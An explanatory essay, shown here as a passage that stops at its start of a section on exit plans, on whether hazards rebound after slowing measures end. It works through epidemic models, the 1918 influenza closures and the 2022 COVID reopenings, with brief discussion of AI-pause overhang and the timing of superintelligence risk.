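# Rebound after a hazard-slowing measure is lifted

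## Delay, catch-up and rebound: what is being compared

*After the honeymoon, the divorce* (Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd, 2020) models a population of one million people in which mosquitoes spread an infection that breaks out every year. One year of insecticide that halves the average mosquito's lifespan brings the infection close to zero. No seasonal outbreak occurs in the next two years, but the outbreak in the third year peaks at about eight times the old level.

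Insecticide in this model is a *hazard-slowing measure*, an action that holds a hazard back for as long as people keep it up but does not remove its cause. Other examples are restrictions on contact during an epidemic, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away from it), taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and a moratorium on a technology. People use such measures because they often cannot remove the cause. Only two infections, smallpox and rinderpest, have been eradicated, as Hollingsworth and colleagues point out, so most disease control holds down infections that persist.

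Many of these measures eventually end. Critics commonly warn that the hazard will then rebound, and some add that the world will be worse off than if nobody had acted. If that is true of a measure that cannot last, it is a reason never to begin, so it matters what "worse" means.

The proper comparison is with the *no-measure baseline*, the course the hazard would have taken without the measure. Hollingsworth and colleagues could compute this baseline because they were using a model. They ran it with and without the control and divided one total of infections by the other, counting from the day the control began. They call this ratio relative cumulative incidence. Outside a model, the baseline can only be estimated, and much of any dispute over rebound is about that estimate.

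The baseline can also differ from conditions before the measure, though the two are easily confused. In the mosquito model they are the same, because the infection had settled into a regular yearly pattern and would have stayed in it. A peak eight times the old one is therefore also eight times the baseline peak. A new epidemic or a warming climate has no such settled pattern, and its baseline is rising. After the measure ends, the hazard can be far above its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the measure.

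The hazard after the measure ends depends on the *latent stock*, meaning whatever remains or builds up while the measure holds. For an infection, it is the people without immunity. Births add to their number every year, and the infections that would have made them immune do not occur. Under solar geoengineering, it is the greenhouse gas in the air. When missiles come off alert, it is the warheads in store, and during a moratorium, it is the technical inputs that keep improving while nobody may use them. A store of warheads can stay unchanged for years, and some stocks shrink. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, an essay from a research group that studies the course of AI, argues that a ban drives investors and specialists out of a field, and that inputs improve more slowly once a major customer stops buying them.

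### A frozen quantity

Suppose a hazardous quantity stands at 100 and rises by 10 a year. A measure freezes it for three years and is then lifted. Two years after the lifting, the quantity would have been 150 if it had never been frozen.

*Resumption* means that the hazard continues from where it stood, at its old rate. In this example, it grows by 10 a year, from 100 to 120 in two years. *Catch-up* means that it grows faster than before until it meets the baseline. To reach 150 in the same two years, it has to grow by 25 a year. *Excess rebound* means that after the measure ends the hazard is worse than the baseline on some stated yardstick. Here it grows by 35 a year and reaches 170.

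| Path | Growth after release, per year | Level two years after release | Level summed over all five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-measure baseline | 10 | 150 | 625 |
| Resumption | 10 | 120 | 520 |
| Catch-up | 25 | 150 | 550 |
| Excess rebound | 35 | 170 | 570 |

The last column measures cumulative harm, assuming each year's harm is proportional to the level. The table therefore compares paths by peak (the highest level reached), speed and cumulative harm, and these yardsticks can rank the same paths differently. The catch-up path never rises above the baseline, but it climbs two and a half times as fast as the baseline ever does, so it is an excess rebound by speed but not by peak. Calling such a path "worse than doing nothing" or "harmless" is incomplete unless the yardstick is named. The path that ends at 170 is worse than the baseline on both peak and speed, yet it does less cumulative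 harm over the five years (570 against 625).

That last result depends on when one stops counting. One year after the release, all three paths are still below the baseline, with the steepest at 135 and the baseline at 140. The steepest path crosses the baseline a few weeks later. If it then runs parallel to the baseline and 20 points above it, its cumulative harm overtakes the baseline's during the eighth year, and from then on the freeze looks like a mistake by every measure.

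The mosquito model has the same property. Over the first two years, the treated population has far fewer infections than the untreated one. By the third-year outbreak, its cumulative total is up to 50% higher, and it stays higher until the seventh year. A trial that ended after two years would have reported a success. Hollingsworth and colleagues suspect that field researchers seldom see the effect partly because they tend to track cases over short periods and do not add up the total from the start.

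The latent stock gives some idea of which path to expect. When a moratorium on a technology ends, the inputs available are at most those that would have existed by that year anyway. Nothing obvious pushes the technology past its baseline, so the worry is how fast it catches up. The "overhang" argument against pausing AI expresses this worry. Overhang is the gap between what a paused technology can do and what it could quickly do with the inputs available. A hazard can rise above its baseline level only if it has a driver that the baseline would have lacked. The mosquito infection has such a driver because people without immunity accumulate while the insecticide is used, whereas yearly outbreaks would otherwise have kept their number down.

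### When putting harm off is worth something

*Deferral* is the general case in which a measure moves harm to a later date without reducing it. Its value depends on how the harm arises. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk in *Superintelligence* (2014), and *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, explains the difference. A *state risk* comes with being in a certain condition and accumulates with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *transition risk* (also called a "step risk" in the entry) comes with the passage from one condition to another, and its size does not in general depend on how long the passage takes.

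In the first case, the frozen quantity is a state risk, such as the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear launch, measured on some scale. Each year of the freeze lowers the cumulative total relative to the baseline, and catch-up does not reverse this. When the catch-up path meets the baseline, its cumulative total is 75 points lower, and it stays 75 points lower. Only a path that rises above the baseline can reduce that difference.

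Suppose instead that the harm comes once, on the day the quantity passes 150. On the baseline, that happens at the end of year five. Resumption delays it to the end of year eight, catch-up leaves the date unchanged, and the steepest path brings it forward by about half a year. The three-year delay under resumption does not make the crossing any safer. The EA Forum entry accordingly finds no presumption for or against postponing a transition risk.

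The years gained by a delay are worth something to the people who live through them, and much of medicine can offer no more than that. Any further benefit depends on what people do with the time, such as finishing a vaccine or finding a safer method. If someone reduces the danger during the delay, the harm is no longer merely deferred, and the credit belongs to that work as much as to the delay.

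Waiting is also risky, because other state risks keep accumulating. Let *h* be the background risk per year and *S(T)* the chance that a transition at time *T* goes well. The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is *S(T)* × e^(−*hT*), which is greatest when *S* is growing at the proportional rate *h*. Before then, another year of preparation adds more safety than the year's exposure to background risk takes away. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attributes this rule to a minimal model that Binder published in 2021.

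McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that superhuman AI built that year would carry a 50% chance of existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add roughly 0.0001% a year, ten thousand times less, so waiting is much safer if they are the only risks of delay. McAleese adds that hurrying would be better if all the risks of waiting together exceeded about 1% a year. He calls his estimates very uncertain, so the conclusion is very uncertain too.

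Bostrom favours a shorter delay because he considers only the interests of people now alive, for whom ordinary death is part of the background risk. In most of his scenarios the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when safety progresses at a middling rate, because a short wait is enough if progress is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. By contrast, in his earlier book he judged the state risks of the time before advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk of AI itself, according to the reading-group note *Superintelligence 27*. Much of the difference comes from whose losses he counts, since the earlier judgement is about risks to humanity as a whole.

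So far the speed of the crossing has made no difference. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) work out when it does, using the example of dangerous experiments (the passage is quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, a 2026 business commentary). If growth merely brings the experiments forward, the cumulative risk is unchanged. If the risk at each moment rises more than in proportion to the pace of experimenting (is convex in the pace), faster growth raises the cumulative risk.

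Suppose a quantity frozen at 100 climbs to 150 once the measure is lifted. If the risk at each moment equals the speed of the climb, the total risk is 50 units whether the climb takes five years at 10 a year or two years at 25. If the risk equals the square of the speed, the slow climb totals 5 × 100 = 500 units and the fast one 2 × 625 = 1,250. Catch-up is therefore dangerous in its own right only where risk rises more than in proportion to speed, for instance because people or ecosystems need time to adapt. Whether it does is a factual question about each hazard, which the shape of the curve can't settle.

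### Effects that resemble rebound

Displacement happens while the measure is still in force. If one country bans a line of research and its scientists continue it abroad, the hazard appears to be under control in the country's figures but not in the world's. When the ban ends and the scientists return, the national figures jump, although the world total may hardly change. The remedy is to measure the baseline and the outcome for the same set of actors.

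Energy economists use "rebound effect" in yet another sense. A car that needs less fuel per kilometre is cheaper to drive, so its owner drives more, and the extra driving cancels part of the fuel saving. This effect does not depend on lifting a measure, and it lasts as long as the efficient car does.

The most common confusion about second waves is to judge them against the first wave instead of the baseline without controls. Suppose an epidemic would have peaked at 1,000 cases a day without controls, but controls keep the first wave to 200, and a second wave reaches 700 after they end. The second wave is three and a half times the first but still well below the baseline peak. Successful controls make this pattern likely because they keep the first wave small. There is an excess rebound in peak only if the later wave passes 1,000.

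### Ending a measure and losing it

All these comparisons treat a measure as ending on a single date, but measures end in different ways. Some are temporary from the start, such as the field trials of mosquito control in a review that Hollingsworth and colleagues cite, which ran for between five months and ten years. Officials who lift a measure deliberately can check the latent stock first and choose when to lift it. In the seasonal version of the model, the size of the excess depends more on the day the control ends than on how long it lasted. Officials can also lift a measure gradually. AI Impacts observes that legislatures tend to extend temporary bans, and that some restrictions usually remain when a ban does end, so a complete release like that of the frozen quantity may be rare in regulation.

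Deliberately ending a measure against one hazard can also unintentionally end control of another. The mosquito that carries Zika also carries dengue, so a government that stops spraying when a Zika epidemic ends also stops controlling dengue, among people who have lost some of their immunity to it in the meantime.

Other measures lapse or fail because money or public support runs out, or because mosquitoes evolve resistance to the insecticide. In that last case, the release begins while spraying continues, and Hollingsworth and colleagues warn that total infections could exceed the baseline before officials discover the resistance. Failure also tends to coincide with war or natural disaster, when records are poor and other causes of disease are present, so an excess rebound of this kind is hard to observe even where one has occurred.

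## Lifting controls on a new epidemic

When an infection is new, nobody is immune, so the latent stock is the whole population. Closed schools, stay-at-home orders and masks reduce the number of people each case infects, but they make nobody immune. Anyone who escapes infection while the controls last can catch it afterwards, so a second wave is the normal result of lifting them early. In the simplest epidemic model, there is a definite answer to whether this leaves people worse off than no controls at all.

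The model comes from a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick. It divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people, and assumes the recovered are permanently immune. Let *s* and *i* be the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and let γ be the rate at which infected people recover, so that an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and no controls apply. When only a share *s* is still susceptible, one case infects R0 × *s* people on average. Once *s* is below 1/R0, that number is less than one and the infection declines without any controls. The corresponding immune share, 1 − 1/R0, is the *herd immunity threshold*, which is half the population if R0 is 2.

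An uncontrolled epidemic continues past the threshold because the share of people infected peaks at that moment and each case still infects almost one other person. The *final size*, *r*, is the share of the population that has caught the infection by the end, and it solves ln(1 − *r*) + R0 × *r* = 0. For R0 = 2 it is 79.7%. The 29.7 percentage points beyond the threshold are the *epidemic overshoot*. Evain and Loeb (2023), in *Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology*, calculate an overshoot of 14.7 points when R0 is 1.2 and 23 points when R0 is 4. The overshoot is largest between these values, because a very contagious infection has such a high threshold that few people are left to catch it afterwards.

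If no vaccine or better treatment ever arrives, a temporary measure can reduce the overshoot but cannot hold the total below the threshold. As long as too many people are susceptible, a few imported cases will start the infection growing again.

### Why controls cannot backfire in the basic model

Let Rc be the number of people one case would infect in a wholly susceptible population while controls are on. Now consider the quantity

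*V* = *i* + *s* − ln(*s*)/R0.

An infection moves a person from *s* to *i* and leaves their sum unchanged, while recoveries lower the sum at the rate γ*i*. Meanwhile *s* shrinks at the proportional rate γRc*i*, so the last term, −ln(*s*)/R0, grows at the rate γ*i* × Rc/R0. Adding these up gives

rate of change of *V* = −γ*i*(1 − Rc/R0).

Without controls Rc equals R0, and *V* is constant. With controls *V* falls. Nothing in the model makes it rise.

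The infected share is *i* = *V* − *f*(*s*), where *f*(*s*) = *s* − ln(*s*)/R0. The function is U-shaped, with a minimum of (1 + ln R0)/R0 at the herd immunity threshold, *s* = 1/R0. The infected share can therefore never exceed *V* − (1 + ln R0)/R0, and an uncontrolled epidemic reaches that maximum as it crosses the threshold. A new epidemic starts with *V* = 1 and *V* never rises above 1, so no wave can exceed the uncontrolled peak, either during the controls or after them.

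A similar argument applies to the total number infected. When the infection has died out, *i* = 0 and *f*(*s*) = *V*, which is at most 1. Because *f* is U-shaped, *s* must lie between the share left uninfected by an uncontrolled epidemic and 1. So at least as many people escape infection as would without controls. If lifting the controls sets off another wave, the further *V* has fallen, the lower that wave's peak and the smaller the final total.

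There is no excess rebound here even when it is measured by speed. At any given *s*, a population that has used controls has no more infected people than an uncontrolled one, and each of them passes the infection on no faster, so daily new infections never exceed the uncontrolled maximum.

The proof holds however strict the controls are, however long they last and however often a government imposes them. It requires a closed population, lasting immunity and a return to the old R0 after lifting, though a few imported cases add no more to *V* than their own tiny share of the population. Evain and Loeb use a rescaled version of *V*, which they call the energy of the epidemic. Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2021) reach the same result by a different method in *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*. They derive exact formulas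 for the peak and the final size after one period of controls, and the final size is always smaller than it would be without controls.

### The case of R0 = 2

With R0 = 2, the lowest value of *f* is (1 + 0.693)/2 = 0.847. Without controls, the epidemic therefore peaks with 1 − 0.847, or 15.3%, of the population infected at once, and 79.7% are eventually infected.

Suppose a government stops all transmission when 10% have caught the infection. At that moment *s* = 0.9 and *f*(*s*) = 0.953, so 4.7% are infected and the rest of the 10% have recovered. The 4.7% recover without infecting anyone, and *V* falls by the same amount, to 0.953. The government then lifts the controls, and a few travellers bring the infection back. The new wave peaks at 0.953 − 0.847 = 10.6%, and the total who have ever been infected reaches 75.9%.

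If the government stops transmission at the first cases, almost nobody is infected, so *V* can barely fall. However long the suppression lasts, it only delays the epidemic, which still peaks with 15.3% of the population infected and eventually infects 79.7%. If the government instead waits until half the population has caught the infection and then stops all transmission, the 15.3% who are infected at that moment recover without passing it on, *V* drops to its minimum, and the total stays at 50%.

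| Start of full suppression | Highest share infected at once | Total infected |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 15.3% | 79.7% |
| At the first cases | 15.3%, later | 79.7% |
| When 10% have caught the infection | 10.6% | 75.9% |
| When 17% have caught it | 7.7%, in each of two waves | 72.8% |
| When 50% have caught it | 15.3% | 50% |

Starting the suppression at the point that minimises total infections leaves the peak as high as if nobody had acted. The peak is lowest with a much earlier start, when about 17% have caught the infection, because the waves before and after the suppression are then equally high. Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat (2026), in *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models*, find that weaker and more realistic controls involve the same conflict between lowering the peak and lowering the total. In their main example, R0 is 1.8 and the measure cuts transmission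 by 30% for four times the average length of an infection. The peak is lowest if the measure starts when about 12% have caught the infection, and the total is lowest if it starts at about 30%. The later start lowers the total only from 66% to 63% but makes the highest wave almost twice as high. Based on these numbers, Rozán and colleagues lean towards minimising the peak, though they add that other parameters could change the balance.

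### "Too early" compared with what

Several modelling papers warn that early or strict controls do badly, but these warnings don't prove excess rebound. Fujiwara and colleagues write in their abstract that the peak and the final size "could be larger if the intervention starts too early", but they mean larger than with a better-timed intervention. By their formula, the final size is still smaller than with no intervention.

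Evain and Loeb are blunter, likening an early, intensive measure to a free loan, because it saves lives at first and then society has to pay it back. *V* falls in proportion to the number of people infected, so the same restrictions achieve more when infections are common. In one of their simulations, four weeks of well-timed moderate control (Rc = 0.8) leave fewer people infected in the long run than six weeks of badly timed stricter control (Rc = 0.7). After 26 weeks, however, the stricter control appears better. They trace a dispute among modellers to this difference in time horizon, since some had counted deaths up to a fixed date and others to the end of the epidemic.

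They also study a government that lets infections rebound, but never beyond what its hospitals can take. Suppose R0 is 3 and hospitals fill up when 15% of the population is infected. The government steps in at some lower level, holds infections there, and lifts the controls as soon as the rebound will stay under 15%. The final size is the same whether it steps in at 5% or at 10%, because a rebound that peaks at 15% fixes *V* at the moment of release, and *V* alone determines the total. Starting at 5% only makes the controls longer and harsher than starting at 10%. The shortest controls, about 7.6 weeks, come from waiting until 13.6%. Waiting that long would require estimating infections more accurately than any health ministry has done in a new epidemic, and a small misjudgement would fill the hospitals.

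All of this assumes that no vaccine will ever come, as Evain and Loeb state. A vaccine that blocks infection moves people out of the susceptible group without infecting anybody. With R0 = 2, a government that suppresses the infection from the first cases and then vaccinates half the population has no epidemic when it reopens. Early suppression, which has no lasting value in the table, is therefore the most valuable option if a vaccine arrives in time.

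Studies also often compare the second wave with the first. *What is the potential for a second peak* (Pires, Crokidakis and colleagues, 2020) modelled COVID-19 in Brazil, where about 40% of workers were in the informal economy and often could not afford to stay at home. If the government relaxed its rules after 7 days of falling case numbers, the second peak was larger than the first. After 15 days it was smaller, and after 30 days there was none. This comparison is useful for choosing when to relax the rules, but it leaves out what would have happened with no measures at all.

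### Relaxing the assumptions

The proof compares two epidemics with the same R0, so it doesn't cover a delay that moves the epidemic into a season when the infection spreads more easily. Suppose R0 is 1.5 in summer and 2.5 in winter and, as an extreme case, the whole epidemic fits into one season. An uncontrolled summer epidemic peaks with 6.3% of the population infected and infects 58% in total. If the government suppresses it from the first cases and reopens in winter, the peak is 23.3% and the total is 89%, so both show an excess rebound.

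Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues (2020), in *Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period*, found a less extreme version of this. They simulated a single period of distancing, using estimates of seasonality and immunity from two coronaviruses that cause common colds. In the runs with seasonal transmission, the wave after distancing ended could exceed the uncontrolled epidemic, because distancing had kept people susceptible until the cold months. *The COVID-19 pandemic preparedness simulation tool* reports the same danger for isolating sick people. Isolation normally delays and lowers the peak, but it increases deaths if the delay pushes the peak into a season of higher transmission. A delay can also move an epidemic out of winter. Johns Hopkins' review of the Kissler paper notes that its results ranged from continuing peaks every two years to complete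 elimination after the first wave, depending on quantities that nobody had yet measured well.

*A more transmissible variant.* A new variant can also produce excess rebound. Suppose a variant with R0 = 3 arrives from abroad while a country is suppressing a virus with R0 = 2. After controls are lifted, the variant infects 94% of the population, with 30% infected at the peak. Without controls, the original virus would already have infected 79.7%. If recovery from it protected against the variant, each variant case would infect only 3 × 0.203 = 0.6 others, and the variant would not spread. The size of the excess depends on how well earlier infection protects. A variant that evades immunity would spread through the uncontrolled population as well, and much of the difference would disappear.

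*Waning immunity.* When recovered people become susceptible again, *V* can rise, and a long suppression can lose what it had gained. In the example with suppression from 10% onwards, the 10% may have lost their immunity by the time the government reopens, which brings the second wave back to 15.3%. The wave gets hardly any larger than that if immunity lasts much longer than an infection, since a population with almost nobody infected cannot have a *V* above 1 unless more people are immune than the uncontrolled epidemic would have left. By the date of the late wave, however, the uncontrolled population would have had its big wave years before and settled to a low, steady level of infection. The late wave is far above that level, though no higher than the wave it replaced. Whether the long-run total can also exceed the baseline, as in the mosquito model, is a question about infections that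 are already established.

*Overwhelmed hospitals.* Deaths per infection rise when patients cannot get a bed. Kantner and Koprucki (2020), in *Beyond just "flattening the curve"*, simulated an uncontrolled COVID-19 epidemic in Germany with R0 = 2.7. At the peak, critical patients outnumbered the model's 30,000 intensive-care beds by 16.7 to 1, and beds were short for about 57 days. They assumed, but did not measure, death rates of 31% for critical patients with a bed and 62% for those without. About a million people died in the simulation.

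Limited hospital capacity does not reverse the basic result, since the wave after release has neither a higher peak nor a larger total than the uncontrolled one. It is the best reason for lowering the peak. But it magnifies any excess caused by winter or a variant, because almost none of the additional patients at the peak can get a bed.

*Behaviour after lifting.* People also cut their contacts without being ordered to when many around them are ill, so the true baseline without measures is lower than the uncontrolled curve. Evain and Loeb therefore treat their estimates of what policy can save as upper limits. No formula predicts how people will behave after a lockdown. If they are as careful as they would have been without one, the comparison still holds. If they are tired of caution, or believe that lifting means the danger is over, they may mix more than they would have in the uncontrolled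 epidemic, and excess rebound is possible again.

Differences between people change the details of rebound more than the principle. *Basic concepts for the Kermack and McKendrick model with static heterogeneity* (2023) lets susceptibility and infectiousness vary from person to person. In that model, an epidemic that ends naturally does not return, but one that ends under controls above a critical strength returns when they are lifted. Rozán and colleagues find that, in a model with a network of contacts, masks and ventilation lead to a lower second peak and fewer total infections than stay-at-home orders with the same initial effect on R0.

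### American cities in 1918

In the autumn of 1918, cities across the United States closed schools, churches and theatres to slow influenza. They acted at different times, and most reopened these places within weeks. Three studies published in 2007 used these differences to estimate the closures' effects.

Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007), in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*, compared 17 cities. Cities that took several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than those that did not. Their total excess mortality was only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. In the basic model, suppression also lowers the peak more than the total. The suppression that halves the peak in the table above reduces the total by about 9%.

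In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson (2007) asked why some cities had one peak of deaths and others had two. They had partial data on the timing of measures for 23 cities. The most effective measures, those of San Francisco, St. Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City, cut transmission by up to 30–50%. They also concluded that people voluntarily reduced their contacts when many were dying. A city's death rate in 1918 correlated with its death rate in 1917, so some of the difference between cities predated the pandemic.

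The largest of the three is *Nonpharmaceutical interventions implemented by US cities during the 1918-1919 influenza pandemic* (2007), by the medical historian Howard Markel and colleagues. It covers 43 cities over 24 weeks, from September 1918 to February 1919. In that time, 115,340 more people than normal died of pneumonia and influenza, or 500 per 100,000. The most common combination of measures, school closures with a ban on public gatherings, lasted a median of four weeks. Markel and colleagues ranked the cities by how late they had acted and correlated that ranking with their outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cities that acted later reached their peak sooner after acting (−0.74), and they had higher peaks (0.31) and higher total mortality (0.37). Cities that kept measures in place longer had lower total mortality (−0.39). Apart from the −0.74, these correlations are modest. Squaring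 0.37 gives about 0.14, so timing accounts for roughly a seventh of the variation in how cities ranked on total mortality.

Second waves followed reopening. Denver dropped its ban on gatherings and reopened its schools for a time, and its excess death rate rose again after falling, according to the extracts from Markel's paper in Marginal Revolution's *What Worked in 1918-1919?* (2020). *Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes*, a review of the same literature, reports that cities with a strong first wave tended to have a weak second one, and vice versa. We would expect this pattern if people who were not infected in the first wave remained susceptible.

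None of this is excess rebound, since cities with earlier and longer measures had fewer deaths in total, including those in second waves. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. All 43 cities took at least one kind of measure, so the data can be used to compare early measures with late ones and long with short, but not measures with no measures. The 24-week window leaves out anything that happened later. The measures were also not assigned at random, and cities that acted early may have differed in other ways.

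There was also a dispute over what caused the reductions. CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic*, a news report on the two smaller studies, includes one critic's objection that nobody will ever know what people really did, as opposed to what officials told them to do. Hatchett answers that the outcome matters more than how much of the caution was official and how much was private. He is probably right for a mayor deciding whether to close the theatres, but less so for rebound, because private caution does not end on the day the mayor lifts the ban.

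### Hong Kong, New Zealand and mainland China in 2022

Three places that had kept COVID-19 almost entirely out for two years lost or gave up that control in 2022. By then each had vaccines, unlike the cities of 1918, and faced the Omicron variant, which spread far faster than the original virus.

Omicron broke through Hong Kong's controls in January 2022 while they were still in force, and the government tightened them as the wave grew. Only about a quarter of people over 80 had received any dose of vaccine. The wave had killed about 9,000 people by the end of May, or around 1,200 per million inhabitants, and most of them were old and unvaccinated. A little over 200 people had died of Covid in the previous two years. In March the city's daily death rate was among the highest reported anywhere during the pandemic.

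New Zealand gave up trying to eliminate COVID-19 in October 2021, when it could not stamp out an outbreak of the Delta variant. It replaced lockdowns with graded restrictions in December, reopened its border in stages between February and July 2022, and dropped most of the remaining rules in September. Well over 90% of its oldest people had received two vaccine doses before Omicron spread. It counted roughly 2,300 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022, or about 450 per million. Deaths from all causes over 2020–2022 stayed close to the number expected from earlier years.

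Mainland China lifted its controls fastest. It relaxed some rules in November 2022, abandoned mass testing and most compulsory quarantine on 7 December, and ended quarantine for arrivals a month later, in the middle of winter. At the end of November, about two-thirds of people over 80 had received a full first course of vaccine and only 40% had received a booster. In Hong Kong's wave, McMenamin and colleagues (2022) estimated that two doses of CoronaVac, one of the two main Chinese vaccines, prevented about 70% of severe and fatal cases among people over 60, and three doses prevented about 98%. By late January, the chief epidemiologist of China's disease-control centre said that about 80% of the population had caught the virus.

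| Place | Vaccination of people over 80 before the wave | End of controls | Deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | About a quarter had any dose | Failed in January 2022 | About 1,200 in five months |
| New Zealand | Well over 90% had two doses | In stages over most of a year | About 450 by the end of 2022 |
| Mainland China | About two-thirds had a full course, 40% a booster | Within about a month | From 60 to 3,100 in two months |

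The range for China is so wide because nobody has a reliable count. The authorities reported about 83,000 deaths between early December and early February, or 60 per million people, but they counted only deaths in hospitals. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, instead used the dates of obituaries that Chinese universities had published for their staff, and extended the pattern to the whole country using the frequency of death-related internet searches. They estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people over 30 in December and January (95% interval 0.71 to 4.43 million), or about 1,300 per million inhabitants (500 to 3,100). The middle estimate is more than twenty times the official count, but the true uncertainty is larger than the interval because university staff are not typical of China and searches for funeral homes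 are an indirect measure of deaths.

Nobody can separate the effect of reopening speed from that of vaccination by comparing only three places that differ in so many ways. Hong Kong kept strict controls throughout its wave and still lost far more people per head than New Zealand, which suggests that protecting the old mattered more than the pace of reopening. China had better vaccination coverage than Hong Kong but reopened all at once, in winter. Its death rate could have been lower than Hong Kong's or more than double it.

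These places almost certainly did not have more deaths than they would have had without controls. Kantner and Koprucki's simulated uncontrolled epidemic in Germany killed about 12,000 people per million, but this is a high estimate of the baseline because Germany's population is older than China's and the simulation assumed that nobody changed their behaviour. The United States and Britain, which had controls of varying strictness, each recorded roughly 3,000 deaths per million by the end of 2022. New Zealand and Hong Kong had far lower death rates than those two countries. So did China on the middle estimate, though the top of its interval is about the same as their rate.

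The answer may well be different for speed. The virus reached most of China's 1.4 billion people in under two months, which is probably faster than the original strain would have spread in 2020, and the obvious reason is that the new variant was more transmissible. If the population had been unvaccinated, the wave could also have caused more deaths than the original strain would have. China lifted its controls more than a year and a half after mass vaccination began. A better comparison for judging how it did so is the death toll it would have had if it had first given boosters to the 60% of over-80s who lacked one and then reopened in spring.

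## Endemic infections and the loss of immunity under control

In the basic model, controls on a new epidemic cannot leave people worse off than no controls if the population is closed and immunity lasts. Both assumptions are nearly true for an epidemic of a few months, but they fail over years. Babies are born without immunity, and people who have had influenza become susceptible again as the virus changes and their protection fades. These newly susceptible people sustain an *endemic* infection, one that is always present in a population. A measure that cuts transmission without immunising anyone doesn't stop people from becoming susceptible, so their number grows for as long as the measure works.

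Hollingsworth and colleagues study this with a simpler model than their mosquito one. One million people live for 60 years on average, and an infection passes directly between them, lasts five days and leaves lifelong immunity. With R0 = 5, the infection settles where one person in five is susceptible, because each case then infects one other on average (5 × 0.2 = 1). Each year about 16,700 babies are born, 3,300 susceptible people die of other causes and 13,300 people catch the infection, so the susceptible pool stays at 200,000. Only about 183 people are infected at any moment.

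That baseline of 183 cases is tiny compared with the peak if nobody were immune, when about 48% of the population would be infected at once. In a new epidemic, that peak is the no-measure baseline, so a later wave can hardly exceed it, whereas almost any outbreak of an endemic infection exceeds 183 cases. The longer the control lasts, the closer the outbreak afterwards comes to the size of an epidemic among people who have never been infected.

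### The honeymoon and the divorce

Suppose a measure cuts transmission by 10%. Each case now infects 0.9 other people instead of one, so the infection declines steeply and the measure looks very effective. After about 20 months, however, births have raised the susceptible share of the population from 20% to 22%, and each case again infects one other person even though the measure is still in force. The infection returns in outbreaks larger than the old steady level, then eventually settles at about 3% fewer infections a year than before the measure. Halving transmission gives a respite of about 17 years and a final reduction of 25%.

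McLean and Anderson described this *honeymoon effect* in 1988, in a study of measles vaccination in developing countries. It happens while the measure is in force and still leaves fewer total infections than there would be without control. Hollingsworth and colleagues add the *divorce effect*, which follows when the measure ends and can leave more. They detect it when relative cumulative incidence (the ratio of total infections with control to those without) rises above 1.

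In the main example, the measure halves transmission for one year, and the infection almost vanishes apart from a few imported cases. About 13,000 people who would have caught it do not, which raises the susceptible pool from its usual 200,000 to about 213,000. On the day the measure ends, each case infects 5 × 0.213 = 1.07 others. The infection therefore grows slowly from very few cases, and a large outbreak begins only about half a year later. The outbreak peaks when the pool is back down to 200,000. Infections continue after the peak and take the pool about as far below 200,000 as it had been above, so the outbreak infects about twice as many people as the excess that had built up.

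The ratio falls towards zero during the control, peaks at about 1.4 in the outbreak and stays above 1 for about two years. (The paper's main text gives 1.4, while a caption in its supplement gives 1.6 for the same run.) Variants of the model produce similar peaks:

| Infection and measure | Highest ratio |
|---|---|
| Steady infection, transmission halved for a year | About 1.4 |
| The same, with immunity that wanes | About 1.45 |
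| The same, in a population growing by 25% a year | 1.67 |
| Seasonal infection, transmission cut by 90% for a year | 1.2 |
| Seasonal mosquito-borne infection, mosquito lifespan halved for a year | About 1.5 |
| Steady infection, half of all newborns vaccinated for a year | Never above 1 |

Hollingsworth and colleagues then tried perfect controls of different lengths on infections with an R0 of up to 20. Every control shorter than 20 years led at some point to more cumulative infections than no control, with a peak excess of 20–60%. A control lasting several decades can avoid this, because by then so many infections would have occurred without control that a single outbreak cannot match them, and many people have died of other causes without ever catching the infection.

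The ratio doesn't stay at its peak. The big outbreak leaves so few susceptible people that cases drop below their usual level and the ratio falls under 1. It then swings above and below 1 by smaller and smaller amounts. The mosquito model takes longer to settle. After the large outbreak in the third year, there are no outbreaks for five years. Each later outbreak pushes the ratio above 1 again, and even around year 30 it still rises slightly above 1.

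In the long run the ratio approaches 1, so the temporary control has hardly changed the total number of cases, but it has changed when people fall ill and how many fall ill at once. Judged by its peak, this is an excess rebound whichever year the count ends. The effect is worst for hospitals, which have to treat several years' worth of patients in a few weeks.

The ratio also gives all infections equal weight. Delaying an infection that mostly kills babies is a benefit even if everyone eventually catches it. Delaying rubella is harmful because the infection does the most damage in pregnancy. Partial vaccination raises the average age of infection, so more women catch rubella in their childbearing years even though fewer people catch it overall.

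These results are all theoretical, and Hollingsworth and colleagues write of what should follow "if our results are validated". The closest support they cite is another model, a much more detailed simulation of individual people and mosquitoes by Hladish and colleagues (2018). After indoor spraying against dengue stopped, incidence in that model was four times the uncontrolled baseline in some years.

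### Why the exit plans failed

If the latent stock causes the rebound, lifting control carefully might reduce the rebound. Hollingsworth and colleagues used the seasonal model to test three ways of using twelve months of control that cut transmission by 90%.

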